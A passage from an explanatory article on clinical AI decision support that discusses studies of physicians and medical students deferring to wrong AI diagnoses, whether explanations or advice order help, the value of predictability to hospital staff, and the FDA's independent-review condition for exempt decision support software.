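The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. But this measure has a similar weakness. Each participant saw two or three cases with wrong advice, and someone who is right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of getting all of those wrong without any influence from the AI. Less accurate students would therefore meet the definition more often, even if they were no more inclined to follow the system.

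Another reason for caution is that the radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of experience on average, still gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% to 80% of the cases with a wrong explanation, depending on the format.

Written explanations didn't clearly improve the physicians' diagnoses either. The physicians gained 17.7 points with an explanation and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

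Whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. The share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when they saw the answer and a written explanation first. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, although the order made no difference to overall final accuracy. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped more if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis. Early advice can stop a doctor from overlooking the right disease, but it can also lead the doctor to the wrong one, so the better order probably depends on how often the system is right.

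### Predictability in daily work

Predictability is still useful in a hospital. A pharmacist who knows that a program lowers the digitalis dose when potassium is low will notice if it doesn't, and can check whether the laboratory result reached the program. A doctor who knows that a system ignores allergies can check for them before following its advice. When staff hand over patients, the doctor going off shift can tell a colleague which test result would change the system's recommendation, so the colleague doesn't have to work it out overnight.

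In each of these situations, someone anticipates what the system will do, so the relevant test is how well people predict its decisions on new cases. The benefits are plausible, but the experiments with radiologists and skin images measured people's diagnoses, so they don't show whether staff who can predict a system better also catch more of its failures.

Choosing a system or an explanation for its predictability alone would be a mistake, because the most predictable format could also be the one that misleads readers most when the system is wrong. Staff who can always predict a system might also stop checking it. A hospital needs to know how often clinicians follow correct advice, how often they follow wrong advice, and whether patients are better off than if the clinicians had worked without the system.

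### The FDA's condition

In the United States, some clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health care professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they make decisions about a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026).

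Software must also meet three other conditions to qualify, which rule out software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. The FDA treats software that fails a condition as a device, but failing doesn't make it illegal. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, so its approach to language models may change.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also give clinicians the relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA is also concerned about *automation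 bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to be worse when time is short.

A high predictability score would not show that software meets this condition. An observer can predict a recommendation without knowing what evidence supports it or whether the developers tested the software on similar patients. The invented record for the patient with asthma would get a perfect score even though it omits the fact that a doctor most needs for an independent review. The condition also concerns whether doctors can reach their own judgment, and a doctor who can only repeat the system's argument is still relying on the system.

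The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition. Such a test could include deliberately wrong recommendations, such as propranolol for a patient with asthma. The developers would count how many of the wrong recommendations clinicians reject and how many of the right ones they still accept.
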